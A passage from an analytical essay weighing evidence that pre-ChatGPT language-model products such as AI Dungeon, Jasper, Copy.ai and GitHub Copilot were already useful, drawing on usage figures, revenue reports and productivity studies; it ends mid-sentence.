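GPT-3 continues the text. Latitude, the company Walton founded with his brother Alan, blocked certain tokens to make the output better or safer. It also cut each completion at a natural stopping point, because a model often stops mid-sentence when it reaches its length limit. The game adds the trimmed passage to the story and waits for the player's next action. A player who dislikes the passage can edit it, undo it or ask for another. Whatever the player keeps goes into the next prompt, so rejecting bad passages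 also steers the model.

Mistakes did little harm in AI Dungeon. In TechBuzz's November 2020 profile *A Wizard, a Gamer, and a Robot Walk Into A Tavern*, Alan Walton said that GPT-3 made basic logic errors fairly often and nobody should want it as a doctor, but that it worked very well for entertainment.

### An audience that arrived before GPT-3

The hackathon version ran on the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and offered a menu of actions that the model had written. Many of the actions made no sense, such as "You attack me with a slice of bread; you don't get a chance." A few thousand people played it.

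In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Walton put it into the game, replaced the menu with a box where players could type anything, and released the new version in December. About 100,000 people played it in the first week. After six weeks the game had more than a million players and 6 million stories, according to Utah Business.

Players came even though the game was awkward to start. They had to run Walton's code through Google Colab, a service for running programs on Google's computers. Each new session copied five gigabytes of model data, which cost the host 30 or 40 cents. The bill reached $50,000 in three days, and Walton took the game down until fans helped him distribute the model directly between players' computers.

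AI Dungeon's use rose suddenly three years before ChatGPT, without RLHF or instruction tuning. But Walton had changed the model and the interface at the same time, so it is hard to say which attracted the players. It is also hard to separate the effects of the model and the interface in ChatGPT's case.

Latitude moved its paying players to GPT-3 in July 2020, after several weeks of side-by-side tests and fine-tuning, according to the AI Dungeon announcement. Latitude named the new version Dragon and charged $10 a month for it. In *GPT-3 space opera* (2020), the blogger Sotala recalled the old game as amusing "but very quickly incoherent," and found that Dragon gave a perfectly fitting response much of the time. In Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), the AI researcher Janelle Shane compared two games she had played as a goose, about eight months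 apart, and found the newer model much better at keeping track of her wings and beak. Walton told the magazine that many test players had offered to pay to keep using GPT-3.

These are good reasons to think that GPT-3 made a better game than GPT-2, but the improvement is much harder to see in the number of players. Publishers Weekly reported more than a million monthly users in August 2020, and TechBuzz reported more than 2 million that November. In February 2021, when Latitude announced a $3.3 million investment, TechBuzz reported 1.5 million, which Game World Observer attributed to the studio. Currier, whose firm led that investment, gave a figure of a million in *Why NFX Invested in Latitude*. In early 2022 Lee reported more than 1.5 million users and an average of 150,000 new players a month in *‘AI Dungeon’ Creator Nick Walton Uses AI to Generate Infinite Gaming Storylines*. If Lee's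 1.5 million is also a monthly count, about as many people were leaving as joining.

The figures are rough and probably all come from the company. The doubling in the autumn of 2020 may be real, since GPT-3 was getting a lot of press and the game was one of the few ways for the public to try it. But the audience had fallen by a quarter three months later. Over a year and a half, it seems to have stayed between 1 and 2 million.

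Even that may be too high. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) cited a figure from OpenAI's website of more than 20,000 players a day. But 1.5 million monthly players would mean an average of at least 50,000 a day, even if each person played on only one day. Unless OpenAI's figure was out of date or covered only the players using GPT-3, one of the two counts is far off.

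After a free trial, only subscribers could use Dragon, so most of the million or more players may never have seen the better model. This might be why Dragon had no visible effect on the monthly totals. The number of subscribers would be the right measure, but none of these reports gives it.

### A content filter and a $200,000 bill

In April 2021, according to WIRED, a new OpenAI monitoring system found that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude later wrote in *OpenAI and Filters* that it faced a real risk of being shut down and had two options: build its own filter in very little time, or adopt OpenAI's, which blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games.

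Latitude started testing its own filter on April 26 without telling players. The filter flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop." In VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said the filter had stopped a character who was a mother from hugging her children goodbye. Latitude staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged, which angered players more than the errors did. The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. NovelAI, a planned rival built on an open-source model, gained more than 6,000 members in its online chat group within a few days, before it had a product to try.

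In August Latitude ended the human review. Techdirt's *Game Developer Deals With Sexual Content Generated By Users* (2021) quoted the terms of Latitude's new arrangement with OpenAI, under which requests flagged by OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models instead of being refused.

The anger is some evidence of how much the game meant to its regular players. One told WIRED that she had written more than a million words with the model. A player who had found a security flaw analyzed 188,000 adventures and judged from their wording that 31 percent were sexually explicit. OpenAI was reluctant to serve much of this demand, so a better model could not have turned all of it into growth.

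The game was also expensive to run. In a 2023 article reposted by Newsio, CNBC reported Walton's estimate that Latitude had spent nearly $200,000 a month at its 2021 peak on OpenAI's models and Amazon's servers. That was about as much as it spent on its human employees. A Latitude spokesperson put the cost at around half a cent per call, on a couple of million requests a day. Those figures imply about $300,000 a month, so at least one of them is imprecise, or some requests went to a cheaper model.

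At $10 a month, Latitude needed 20,000 subscribers to cover a $200,000 bill before salaries. That was 1.3 percent of its 1.5 million monthly players, so the target was not absurd. But at half a cent per turn, each subscription covered only 2,000 turns a month. Enthusiasts could use that many, so the players who found the game most useful were also the most likely to lose the company money.

By the end of 2021 Latitude had moved most of the game from OpenAI to a cheaper model from AI21 Labs, and its AI bills later fell below $100,000 a month. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) describes switching the game from the company's largest model, with 178 billion parameters, to one with 17 billion, and making up some of the difference by generating several replies and choosing the best. Although this is a sales document, the switch suggests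 that a model a tenth the size, used this way, was good enough for the players. The game is also limited as evidence about ChatGPT, because it had largely left OpenAI before text-davinci-002 came out in March 2022.

### How a form becomes an advertisement

In 2021, Walton found that marketers were also running up his bill by using *AI Dungeon* to write promotional copy, which Latitude had never expected. They could use a fantasy game this way because its underlying model could write advertisements. Jasper and Copy.ai sold the same ability in products already set up for writing copy.

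*Dave Rogenmoser, CEO and co-founder of Jasper, on the generative AI opportunity*, a 2022 interview published by Kaul, explains how the product worked. Jasper offered more than 50 templates, each for one kind of text. At first it used GPT-3 with no tuning of its own and relied on prompts that included very good examples. Rogenmoser, a former marketer, thought he knew what a good example looked like.

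To use a copywriting tool's template for a Facebook advertisement, a customer fills in a few boxes, such as the company's name, a description of its product and the tone to use. The software adds the description to the end of a hidden prompt containing several product descriptions, each followed by a strong advertisement, and leaves the space for the last advertisement empty. It then sends the prompt to the model. The most likely continuation is an advertisement for the customer's product in the style of the others. The software removes anything past the end of the advertisement and shows the result, and the customer can press the button again for a different one. OpenAI had recommended this technique of prompting by example to developers in 2020, and the template lets customers use it without learning it.

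Rogenmoser guessed that prompting and settings could account for 20 to 30 percent of output quality. He said this was enough to put Jasper consistently ahead of competitors using the same model. Jasper later asked customers to rate its output and used the best results to fine-tune some of its models, though Rogenmoser admitted fine-tuning did not always help.

Customers also used Jasper for more than its original purpose. It launched in January 2021, under the name Conversion.ai, as a tool for writing Facebook and Google advertisements. Users asked for help with blog posts, so the company built an editor that looked something like Google Docs. By the time of the interview, 60 or 70 percent of users were writing blog posts with it. Blog posts are harder than short advertisements for a model that loses coherence over long passages. Rogenmoser said that customers always had to edit the result.

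Copy.ai's founders took longer to find the same market. They built five trial products on GPT-3 before their copywriting tool caught on, according to *Jasper*, a report by Sacra, which researches private companies.

Sacra found that both companies got their start with freelancers whose first language was not English, who generated text and resold it at a markup on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. These sales are better evidence of usefulness than subscriptions alone because clients also paid for the finished work, but they do not show that the clients got good writing or knew where it came from.

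### Jasper's revenue and its conflicting growth rates

Jasper's annual recurring revenue passed $15 million within six months of launch and reached $42.5 million within a year. In October 2022 Jasper (2022) announced that it had raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, roughly 20 times its annual recurring revenue. It had more than 70,000 paying subscribers.

All the sources report that revenue kept growing in 2022, but the published growth rates range from 70 percent to more than 100 percent. The lower rates come from Sacra, including its *AI writing goes enterprise*. The higher ones come from a press release that Jasper (2022) issued a week after ChatGPT came out, and from littlejustin's *The Best New AI Products*, an AI news roundup and a weaker source.

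| Source | Starting ARR | Later ARR | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacra | $42.5 million, first year | $72 million, November 2022 | 70% |
| Sacra | $42.5 million, first year | $75 million, 2022 | 76% |
| littlejustin | about $40 million (implied) | $80 million, 2022 | 100% |
| Jasper | not given | not given | over 100% |

The starting date can explain much of the gap. Jasper's revenue grew from about $15 million in the middle of 2021 to $42.5 million at the end of the year, or roughly 19 percent a month. At that rate, it would have been about $36 million in late November 2021, half the $72 million of November 2022. Jasper may therefore have been comparing November with the previous November, while Sacra compared it with the end of the previous year. Jasper may also have had a better December than Sacra expected.

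Whichever rate is right, Jasper's growth had slowed sharply before ChatGPT. It grew from $42.5 million to $72 million in 11 months, or about 5 percent a month, down from 19 percent in late 2021. It also added fewer dollars in those 11 months (about $30 million) than in its first year ($42.5 million).

Copy.ai was much smaller than Jasper, and its growth was speeding up. Sacra put it at $10 million in November 2022, up 346 percent, which implies about $2.2 million a year earlier. It had grown 20 percent a month for the last six months, which implies a little over $3 million in the spring of 2022. Most of its growth therefore came after that, and after OpenAI had made instruction-tuned models the default in its API and released text-davinci-002. If better models caused the acceleration, they should have helped Jasper too, but Jasper's growth slowed. Marketing may explain more. Jasper began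 with a community of marketers from its founders' earlier work and bought advertisements, while Copy.ai's chief executive attracted customers with popular posts about building the company.

Jasper's customer numbers need the same care. In December 2022 the company wrote that it had "welcomed close to 100,000 paying customers in 2 years." That number seems to count everyone who had ever paid, while the 70,000 subscribers in October seem to be those paying at the time. If so, the difference of almost 30,000 does not show growth over those seven weeks, and perhaps a quarter of Jasper's customers had already left before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Annual recurring revenue hides these departures because it counts a freelancer who subscribes for one month as a full year's income.

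Those who stayed paid an average of about $1,030 a year ($72 million divided by 70,000 subscribers), or $86 a month, well above the $50 a month that Sacra gave as a typical subscription. Jasper charged by the number of words generated, so many customers must have been buying the larger plans.

Jasper and Copy.ai together had about $82 million in annual recurring revenue in November 2022, up from perhaps $45 million at the end of 2021. This falls short of the "hundreds of millions of dollars" that Christiano attributed to language-model applications, though Copilot and rivals such as Writesonic and Rytr would add to the total. It is still a large sum for tools that did not exist when GPT-3 came out, and Jasper earned the early part of it on a model it had not tuned. This is evidence against the strong version of the case for a jump, in which base models had little practical value. Some of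 the money went to OpenAI, since Sacra put both companies' gross margins at 60 percent and the model made up a large part of the other 40 percent.

### What ChatGPT did to Jasper

Rogenmoser learned about ChatGPT from a post in a chat channel that his company shared with OpenAI. ChatGPT did much of what Jasper did, and it was free. He then arranged a call with Sam Altman. According to The Information, Altman said that ChatGPT would not stay free forever, that OpenAI was not trying to compete with its partners, and that he saw ChatGPT more as a better interface than as a technological revolution.

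Customers treated ChatGPT as a substitute anyway. Sacra reported that revenue at Jasper and Copy.ai flattened or fell as individuals and small businesses dropped their subscriptions for free ChatGPT or its later $20 plan. In July 2023 Jasper, which had a little over 150 employees, laid off an unknown number of them, according to Voicebot's *Jasper AI Laying Off Staff 9 Months After $125M Raise* (2023). That September it cut its internal valuation by 20 percent, to about $1.2 billion, and replaced Rogenmoser as CEO with Timothy Young, a former president of Dropbox, according to Maginative's *Jasper Appoints New CEO and Cuts Internal Valuation as AI Growth Slows*.

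It is unclear how far Jasper's revenue fell in 2023, if it fell at all. The company cut its revenue forecast for that year by at least 30 percent, but reports disagree about the original figure. littlejustin put it at $90 million, which would make the new forecast at most $63 million, clearly below 2022 revenue. Maginative put it at $140 million, which would make the new forecast at most $98 million and leave room for some growth. Maginative gave the end of 2022 as the target date, probably a slip for 2023.

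Later figures are less reliable. GetLatka, a database of software companies, lists Jasper as reaching $120 million in November 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the company's layoffs and lowered forecast. It also lists $45 million for January 2021, the month the product launched. Everything-PR's *Jasper AI* put 2024 revenue at $55 million and called this a 54 percent decline, which is correct only if the $120 million is right. From the $75 million of 2022, the drop would be 27 percent.

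Jasper then rebuilt its business around large companies, which wanted things such as a consistent brand voice and control over who could publish what. Young (2024), in *Ushering in Jasper’s next phase of hypergrowth, powered by apps and workflows*, announced that Jasper had more than 850 of these customers and that revenue from them had doubled in a year. The most recent estimate of Jasper's revenue, also from GetLatka, is $88 million in June 2025. If it is about right, revenue took two and a half years to get slightly above its level when ChatGPT appeared.

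Jasper's history offers evidence for both sides. Its subscribers already had a language model useful enough to pay for, and they left when they could get something similar for free or for less than half the price. For them, the big change in late 2022 was the price. On the other hand, Jasper had needed more than 50 templates to cover its customers' requests, and ChatGPT could take any of those requests in plain words. If chat tuning made the templates unnecessary, it removed a large part of what Jasper was selling. A free tool with no tuning and no templates would have shown whether price or tuning mattered more to these customers. OpenAI's Playground came closest, and it drew a far smaller audience than ChatGPT, but it was built for developers and charged for use after a trial.

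### Altman's one category and eight

Altman told Sequoia Capital that viable businesses on the API went from one kind, copywriting, to about eight. The copywriting half of that claim holds up well. Jasper grew faster than any other text product on the API whose revenue is public, and Copy.ai's founders tried five ideas before they, too, settled on copywriting. Rogenmoser, too, said the summer of 2020 was when the output became good enough to use.

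The count of one is less certain. Altman limited it to the businesses "that I can remember," and he left out *AI Dungeon*, although Currier described its maker, Latitude, in 2021 as already the largest consumer of GPT-3 processing. Altman had good reason to remember the game, since he had made a public statement about its content that spring. He may have excluded it deliberately, because a company that spends as much on its model as on its staff might not meet the threshold he had in mind. If he forgot it, he may also have forgotten other small early businesses, which would make the starting number too low and the rise to eight too steep.

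The eight is even vaguer, because Altman dated it to when "ChatGPT 3.5 came out," which could mean the GPT-3.5 models of spring 2022 or ChatGPT itself that November. He has a motive to play down the years before ChatGPT, and the eight goes against that motive, which is a reason to take it somewhat seriously.

OpenAI has never published a dated list of its paying customers showing what each one sold, which would settle the question. Its customers were already trying games, search and feedback analysis by March 2021, but Altman's number refers to how many kinds of business could make money.

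## GitHub Copilot and its spread among programmers

A month after GitHub started selling Copilot, the coding assistant had more than 400,000 subscribers, nearly six times as many as Jasper had that autumn. Copilot's users wrote code as they always had, and suggestions appeared in the file as they typed rather than in a conversation.

### From the open file to a suggestion

GitHub built Copilot as an extension to the code editors that programmers already used. While the programmer types, the extension sends the code and comments just before the cursor to GitHub's servers, which turn them into a prompt for Codex. Codex continues the text, and the editor shows the result, which may be a line or a whole function. The programmer can accept the suggestion, edit it, look through alternatives, or ignore it and keep typing. Whatever ends up in the file can become part of the next prompt, much as the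 story so far does in *AI Dungeon*.

The first version of Copilot drew its prompt only from the file the programmer was editing (GitHub, 2023), and at first it left out everything after the cursor. Even in 2023, models fast enough to keep up with typing could handle only about 6,000 characters, or perhaps 150 lines. Codex could accept more than twice that, so the need for speed seems to have set the limit. If a programmer had defined a function 500 lines earlier, the model had no information about what it did.

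GitHub's *Your AI pair programmer*, the product page during Copilot's preview, advised programmers to write small functions, choose meaningful names and describe each function in a comment. This was in effect advice on writing prompts, though careful programmers already did most of it.

GitHub later widened what the model could read and tested each change by comparing users who had it with users who did not. Adding matching code from other open files raised the number of suggestions people accepted by 5 percent, and letting the model read the code after the cursor as well as before it raised the number by 10 percent. These gains are relative, so an acceptance rate of 20 percent would rise to 21 or 22 percent. If the gains multiply, they total about 16 percent. GitHub reported them in May 2023 without saying when it made either change, but neither change involved training a model to chat.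 The results show Copilot improving in small steps, although people can accept more suggestions without getting more done.

### Why code suited completion

A base model may continue a request with more requests. In source code, however, programmers often write a comment that describes a function and then write the function, so the most likely continuation of the comment is code that does what it describes. One example on GitHub's preview page had a comment about determining whether a text's sentiment is positive, followed by the function name isPositive. The completed function sent the text to a web service and checked the label it returned. The comment was in effect a request, which the model could fulfil just by continuing the file.

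Wrong suggestions also wasted little time. Copilot saves time overall when the typing saved by correct suggestions takes longer than reading all the suggestions. If a line takes 20 seconds to write and 2 seconds to read (made-up but plausible numbers), Copilot saves time as long as more than one suggestion in ten is correct.

The calculation changes if programmers accept wrong code without noticing. If that happens with 1 percent of suggestions, and each mistake takes ten minutes to find and fix, the average time spent per suggestion rises from 2 seconds to 8. Copilot then has to be right 40 percent of the time to break even. Tools like this are therefore most useful to programmers who can spot wrong code quickly.

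Programmers also have ways to catch errors that writers of advertisements lack. In many languages, code with certain kinds of mistake won't run, and many programmers write tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right output. Copilot ran no such checks, and GitHub warned that its suggestions might not even run. Tests also miss many errors, and code with a security hole can pass every ordinary test. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cited researchers at New York University and the University of Calgary who found security vulnerabilities in 40 percent of the Copilot code they examined.

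### What the Codex benchmark measured

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex and HumanEval, a test of 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and an English description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. A solution counts only if it passes all of the automated tests, which average 7.7 per problem. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because they had trained Codex on a large part of GitHub, which already contains solutions to many published puzzles.

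Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems on a single try, while GPT-3 solved none. GPT-J, a model from outside OpenAI whose training text was 8 percent GitHub code, solved 11.4 percent. The largest free model from Tabnine, a leading code-completion company, solved 2.6 percent.

With 100 tries at each problem, Codex solved 70.2 percent. To estimate this figure, the researchers generated n = 200 answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k answers would include at least one of them:

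pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If only 2 of the 200 answers to a problem are correct, the chance of success is 1 percent with one try but about 75 percent with 100 tries. The higher score is therefore relevant only to someone who already has tests and can run them on 100 programs.

Chen and colleagues pointed out that a programmer typing in an editor wants one suggestion and has no tests for picking the right one. They tried choosing the answer whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average. For a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, this raised the share of problems solved from 37.7 percent with one random answer to 44.5 percent.

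GitHub ran its own test, which was closer to everyday programming. It deleted the bodies of Python functions from open-source projects and had Copilot fill them in. Copilot got 43 percent right on the first try and 57 percent within ten. Ten independent tries would almost always have included a correct one, so there must have been many functions that Copilot almost never got right. When the first suggestion was wrong, one of the next nine was right only about a quarter of the time. GitHub's result may also be too high, since the model could have seen some of those functions in training. HumanEval avoids that problem, but its short, self-contained exercises are unlike most work on a large program. Neither test measured whether programmers finished their work sooner.

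Codex's lead over GPT-3 shows how much training on code could add. "Fine-tuning" is a slightly misleading name for that training, which covered 100 billion tokens, about a third as many as GPT-3 was originally trained on. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a GPT model made training converge faster but did not improve the final result. Codex was closer to a new base model for code than to a version of GPT-3 with its existing abilities brought out. Coding ability rose sharply in 2021 because OpenAI trained a model on far more code, without using dialogue or human rankings.

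### From a small preview to 400,000 subscribers

When GitHub announced the Copilot preview in June 2021, hundreds of its developers were using the tool every day, according to its chief executive, Nat Friedman (quoted in Visual Studio Magazine, 2021). He said GitHub would turn it into a paid product if the preview went well. The product page quoted praise from early users, some of whom were not neutral. One was Harri Edwards of OpenAI, a researcher behind Codex, who compared using Copilot in an unfamiliar language to hiring an interpreter.

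More than 1.2 million developers joined the preview over the next 12 months, though GitHub decided how fast to admit them. GitHub claimed that Copilot was writing nearly 40 percent of the code in popular languages such as Python, in files where people had switched it on.

GitHub began charging $10 a month for Copilot in June 2022, which was a better test of demand. On July 26 Microsoft (2022), which owns GitHub, told investors that more than 400,000 people had subscribed in the first month. That is a third of the number who had joined the preview. Many subscribers had presumably used Copilot for months, so their decision to pay is better evidence of its usefulness than the rush of curious people to ChatGPT in its first week is of ChatGPT's.

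At $10 a month, 400,000 subscribers would pay at most $48 million a year, or $40 million if all chose the $100 annual plan. The real figure was lower because GitHub offered a free trial, and some people who signed up in the first month would have canceled before paying. Verified students and maintainers of popular open-source projects got Copilot free, and Microsoft did not say whether the 400,000 included them. If half of the 400,000 paid, revenue would have been $20 million to $24 million a year.

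Even at its maximum, Copilot's revenue that summer was running below Jasper's, which reached $72 million in annual recurring revenue in November with fewer than a fifth as many customers. Adding Copilot's maximum to the November figures for Jasper and Copy.ai gives about $130 million, still short of Christiano's "hundreds of millions of dollars," although Copilot may have added subscribers in the autumn.

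In January 2023 Microsoft (2023) said that more than a million people had used Copilot "to date," but 1.2 million had already used the preview by the previous June. A running total cannot fall, so Microsoft may have counted only people who used Copilot after it went on sale, or it may have rounded down to a million. Either way, the two figures cannot show how fast use grew in the second half of 2022, when a trend would be most useful for judging ChatGPT.

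Reuters' *Microsoft attracting users to its code-writing, generative AI software* (2023) described the numbers as an early sign that people would pay for generative AI. Jasper's customers had been paying for marketing copy since early 2021, but Copilot showed that there was also a market for code. Amazon evidently saw that market too, and released a preview of a rival, CodeWhisperer, in June 2022, the same month that Copilot went on sale.

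### A chat version that GitHub put aside

According to GitHub's *How to build an enterprise LLM application* (2023), the Copilot team first explored a chat interface where developers could ask coding questions. In early testing, people expected far better answers than Copilot could give, and the team gave the idea a lower priority. It returned to chat once customers had become familiar with AI chatbots.

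GitHub's account is some of the best evidence on why code completion came before chat. Someone who stops work to write a question expects a full answer, so a model that is right a third of the time is annoying. The same model can be welcome when it offers to finish a line. The account also shows that adding a chat window to a 2021 model was not enough to make a good chat product, so the interface alone cannot explain ChatGPT's success. It does not settle whether the early chat version failed because the model was too weak, as Christiano would expect, or because OpenAI had not yet trained it for dialogue, as Habryka would.

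In March 2023 GitHub announced Copilot X (GitHub 2023), a plan to adopt GPT-4 in Copilot and add chat, voice, answers to questions about documentation, and help with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Programmers would be able to ask for the code they wanted instead of starting to write it.

Completion continued to improve alongside chat. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* describes replacing Codex with a newer model and using a better filter to choose what to send and show. Suggestions arrived 13 percent faster and users accepted 6 percent more of them, again in relative terms. That gain was smaller than the one GitHub got from letting the model read the code after the cursor. These figures don't suggest that completion improved suddenly when chatbots became popular.

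In January 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported more than 4.7 million paid Copilot subscribers, up 75 percent in a year, which implies about 2.7 million in January 2025. If the 400,000 subscribers in July 2022 were all paying, the number doubled about every 11 months until January 2025 and has grown a little more slowly since. These averages cover a year or more, so they cannot show whether growth sped up when chat arrived.

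The 4.7 million is still Microsoft's latest count of paying subscribers. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported 50 million users, a much looser measure that it did not split into paying and free. It had also started charging by usage, so a subscription no longer represents a fixed amount of revenue. The product has changed too. Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows that by October, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision and come from several companies, were opening more than a third of all pull requests on GitHub. Copilot's recent growth is therefore weak evidence of how useful people found its original suggestions.

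### How far one profession can stand for the rest

Copilot is the clearest case of a successful product before ChatGPT that did not depend on chat. Hundreds of thousands of people signed up for software that continued their text, five months before OpenAI released a model trained for dialogue to the public. For programming, this is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the argument for a jump, which holds that untuned models had little practical value. The evidence has a gap, however, because Copilot ran on a production version of Codex that differed from the models Chen and colleagues tested, and they did not describe what else went into it.

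Copilot is weaker evidence for a steady rise in usefulness. It went from nothing to a popular product in about a year, largely because a single new model was good enough at code. GitHub measured modest gains afterward. Copilot's usefulness seems to have jumped and then improved gradually, though the jump came in 2021 and only for programmers.

Most programmers had not tried Copilot. GitHub said it had 100 million developers in January 2023, so Copilot's 400,000 subscribers were 0.4 percent of them and its 1.2 million preview users were 1.2 percent. Many of those 100 million accounts must belong to students, hobbyists or people who rarely log in, so these percentages understate Copilot's use among professional programmers. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in the same month.

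Programming also has an unusual combination of advantages for a completion tool. Chen and colleagues could collect 159 gigabytes of Python from public projects, whereas much of the text that lawyers or doctors write is confidential. A programmer can run a suggestion and see what happens, but a lawyer may not learn for years that a contract clause was badly worded. A half-finished program also indicates what should come next, and most other jobs have no equivalent. Someone who wants help planning a trip or understanding a letter from the tax office has no unfinished text for the tool to continue.

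Copilot offers one sign that usefulness was spreading, though only within programming. GitHub and OpenAI initially assumed that every programming language would need its own fine-tuned model. At launch, GitHub listed five languages in which the preview worked especially well. OpenAI's models then improved enough for a single model to handle many languages and tasks, so programmers who used less common languages benefited without anyone building a tool for them. Christiano expected this kind of gradual broadening. The nearest comparisons outside programming are advertising copy and stories, where users could also judge a completion quickly and throw it away.

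## Measured gains at work before ChatGPT

People who paid for Copilot or Jasper evidently thought the tools helped them, but subscriptions don't measure how much. Two studies measured how much language models helped workers before ChatGPT. One covers customer-support agents who began using a language model in late 2020. In the other, researchers timed freelance programmers in the spring of 2022. A large gain in either would be evidence against the idea that language models did little for ordinary workers until OpenAI trained one to chat.

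### Suggested replies for support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied support agents at an unnamed Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small firms. Another unnamed firm supplied the company's AI tool. The agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines, answered technical questions by text chat. An average chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time diagnosing the problem.

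During each chat, the tool showed the agent, but not the customer, suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. The agent could send, edit or ignore a suggestion, and the tool offered nothing when it had too little training data for the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the model only as a recent version of GPT, which in late 2020 almost certainly means GPT-3. The supplier had fine-tuned it on past support conversations.

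The main measure was the number of problems an agent resolved per hour. Agents who received the tool had averaged 1.97 before getting it, and the tool raised that by 0.30, or 15.2 percent. The 2024 version of the study covers 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the tool.

Nearly all of the gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, from an average of 43 minutes, and agents handled 0.37 more of them an hour, from an average of 2.4, partly by taking several at once. The share of chats that ended with the problem solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Customer satisfaction did not change, so agents do not seem to have become faster at the customers' expense.

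### How a staggered rollout isolates the effect

Apart from a small pilot, the company did not choose at random who got the tool, so a simple comparison would mislead. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour, almost 50 percent more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got it. But the agents who got it were resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it. Agents also improve with experience, and the work changes with the seasons, for instance around tax deadlines.

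The economists could separate these influences because agents got the tool at different times, so two colleagues doing the same job in the same office might start months apart. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two of the supplier's employees ran the sessions. The company had also limited its budget for the tool, which it considered costly and untested. About 5 percent of the agents in an average team had access in October 2020, and about 70 percent did by January 2021.

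Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana gets the tool in November and Ben gets it in January. Between October and December, Ana goes from 2.0 resolutions an hour to 2.5, while Ben goes from 1.8 to 2.0. Ben's rise of 0.2 is an estimate of how much Ana would have improved anyway, which leaves 0.3 as the effect of the tool. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied it to all the agents at once with a regression:

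yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + β·AIᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of problems agent i resolved per hour in month t. The term δₜ covers whatever affected all agents that month, αᵢ is the agent's constant level of skill, and Xᵢₜ is how many months the agent had been in the job. AIᵢₜ is 1 once the agent has the tool and 0 before, β is the effect of the tool, and εᵢₜ is the part the other terms don't explain. With controls only for month and location, β was 0.47. Adding controls for the individual agent and for experience reduced it to 0.30, so more than a third of the apparent effect had come from which agents got the tool and when.

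The method assumes that agents who started early and agents who started late would otherwise have improved at the same pace. That would be false if managers had chosen people for training who were about to improve for other reasons. According to the supplier's employees, managers mainly tried to avoid having a whole team in training at once. As a check, the economists used the date each agent's team first got access, which depended more on time zones and training schedules than on the individual, and the estimate rose to 0.55. Regressions of this kind can also give misleading results when they compare agents who have just received the tool with agents who already have it. Newer methods that avoid this mostly gave larger effects too, so the 15 percent estimate looks cautious.

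In the August 2020 pilot, the company randomly chose about half of some 50 agents to get the tool. This would have been the cleanest test, but the economists had no record of who was in the control group. They instead compared the 22 agents who got the tool with colleagues who had not yet received it, and found gains of a similar size. With so few agents, this is weak evidence by itself. Still, the pilot is notably early, since OpenAI had opened its API to approved customers only two months before.

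### Which agents gained

The gains varied widely with skill and experience. The least skilled fifth of agents, ranked by their speed, success rate and customer ratings before they got the tool, resolved 36 percent more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their success rate and customer ratings fell slightly. Agents in their first month on the job gained about 0.7 resolutions an hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. The economists put the overall gain for less skilled and less experienced agents at about 30 percent. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, quotes 14 to 15 percent on average and 34 percent for novices, figures that probably come from different drafts.

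The best agents' output kept rising along with everyone else's, which suggests that the weak performers' gains were not only a natural rebound. Some weak performers were presumably having a bad few months and might have improved without help, but if that explained the result, the best agents' output should have fallen back at the same time.

New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months. Agents seem to have learned from the tool, because those who had been using it still did better during outages, when it offered no suggestions, than they had before they got it. Agents followed 38 percent of suggestions on average. Productivity rose about 10 percent for the fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month and close to 25 percent for the fifth who followed the most, although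 agents may have followed more suggestions because the suggestions suited their work.

The economists have few observations of any agent more than five months after the tool arrived, so most of the evidence dates from 2020 and 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. They circulated their first draft in April 2023, so hardly anyone outside the two firms could have known about the gain when people were deciding whether ChatGPT was a breakthrough. At least for one kind of work, this fits the view that language models were already useful and the public had not noticed. But the agents did not have to write prompts, because the customer's message served as the prompt, as half-written code did for Copilot. The result is therefore also compatible with the weak version of the case for a jump.

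### Timing programmers with and without Copilot

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of Copilot that ran from May 15 to June 20, 2022, ending the day before GitHub put it on general sale. The researchers recruited 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. The second group could still search the web and read Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, so the trial compared Copilot with the way programmers normally worked.

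Every programmer had to write the same toy web server in JavaScript. The program only had to take a request, written as a line of text, and return the right response, such as a file's contents or an error code if the file did not exist. It did not have to handle network traffic. The programmers started from a skeleton and could see twelve automated tests. Timing began when GitHub created a programmer's copy of the files and ended when the code passed all twelve. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

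In each group 35 people finished. Those with Copilot took 71.17 minutes on average, and those without took 160.89. The saving is:

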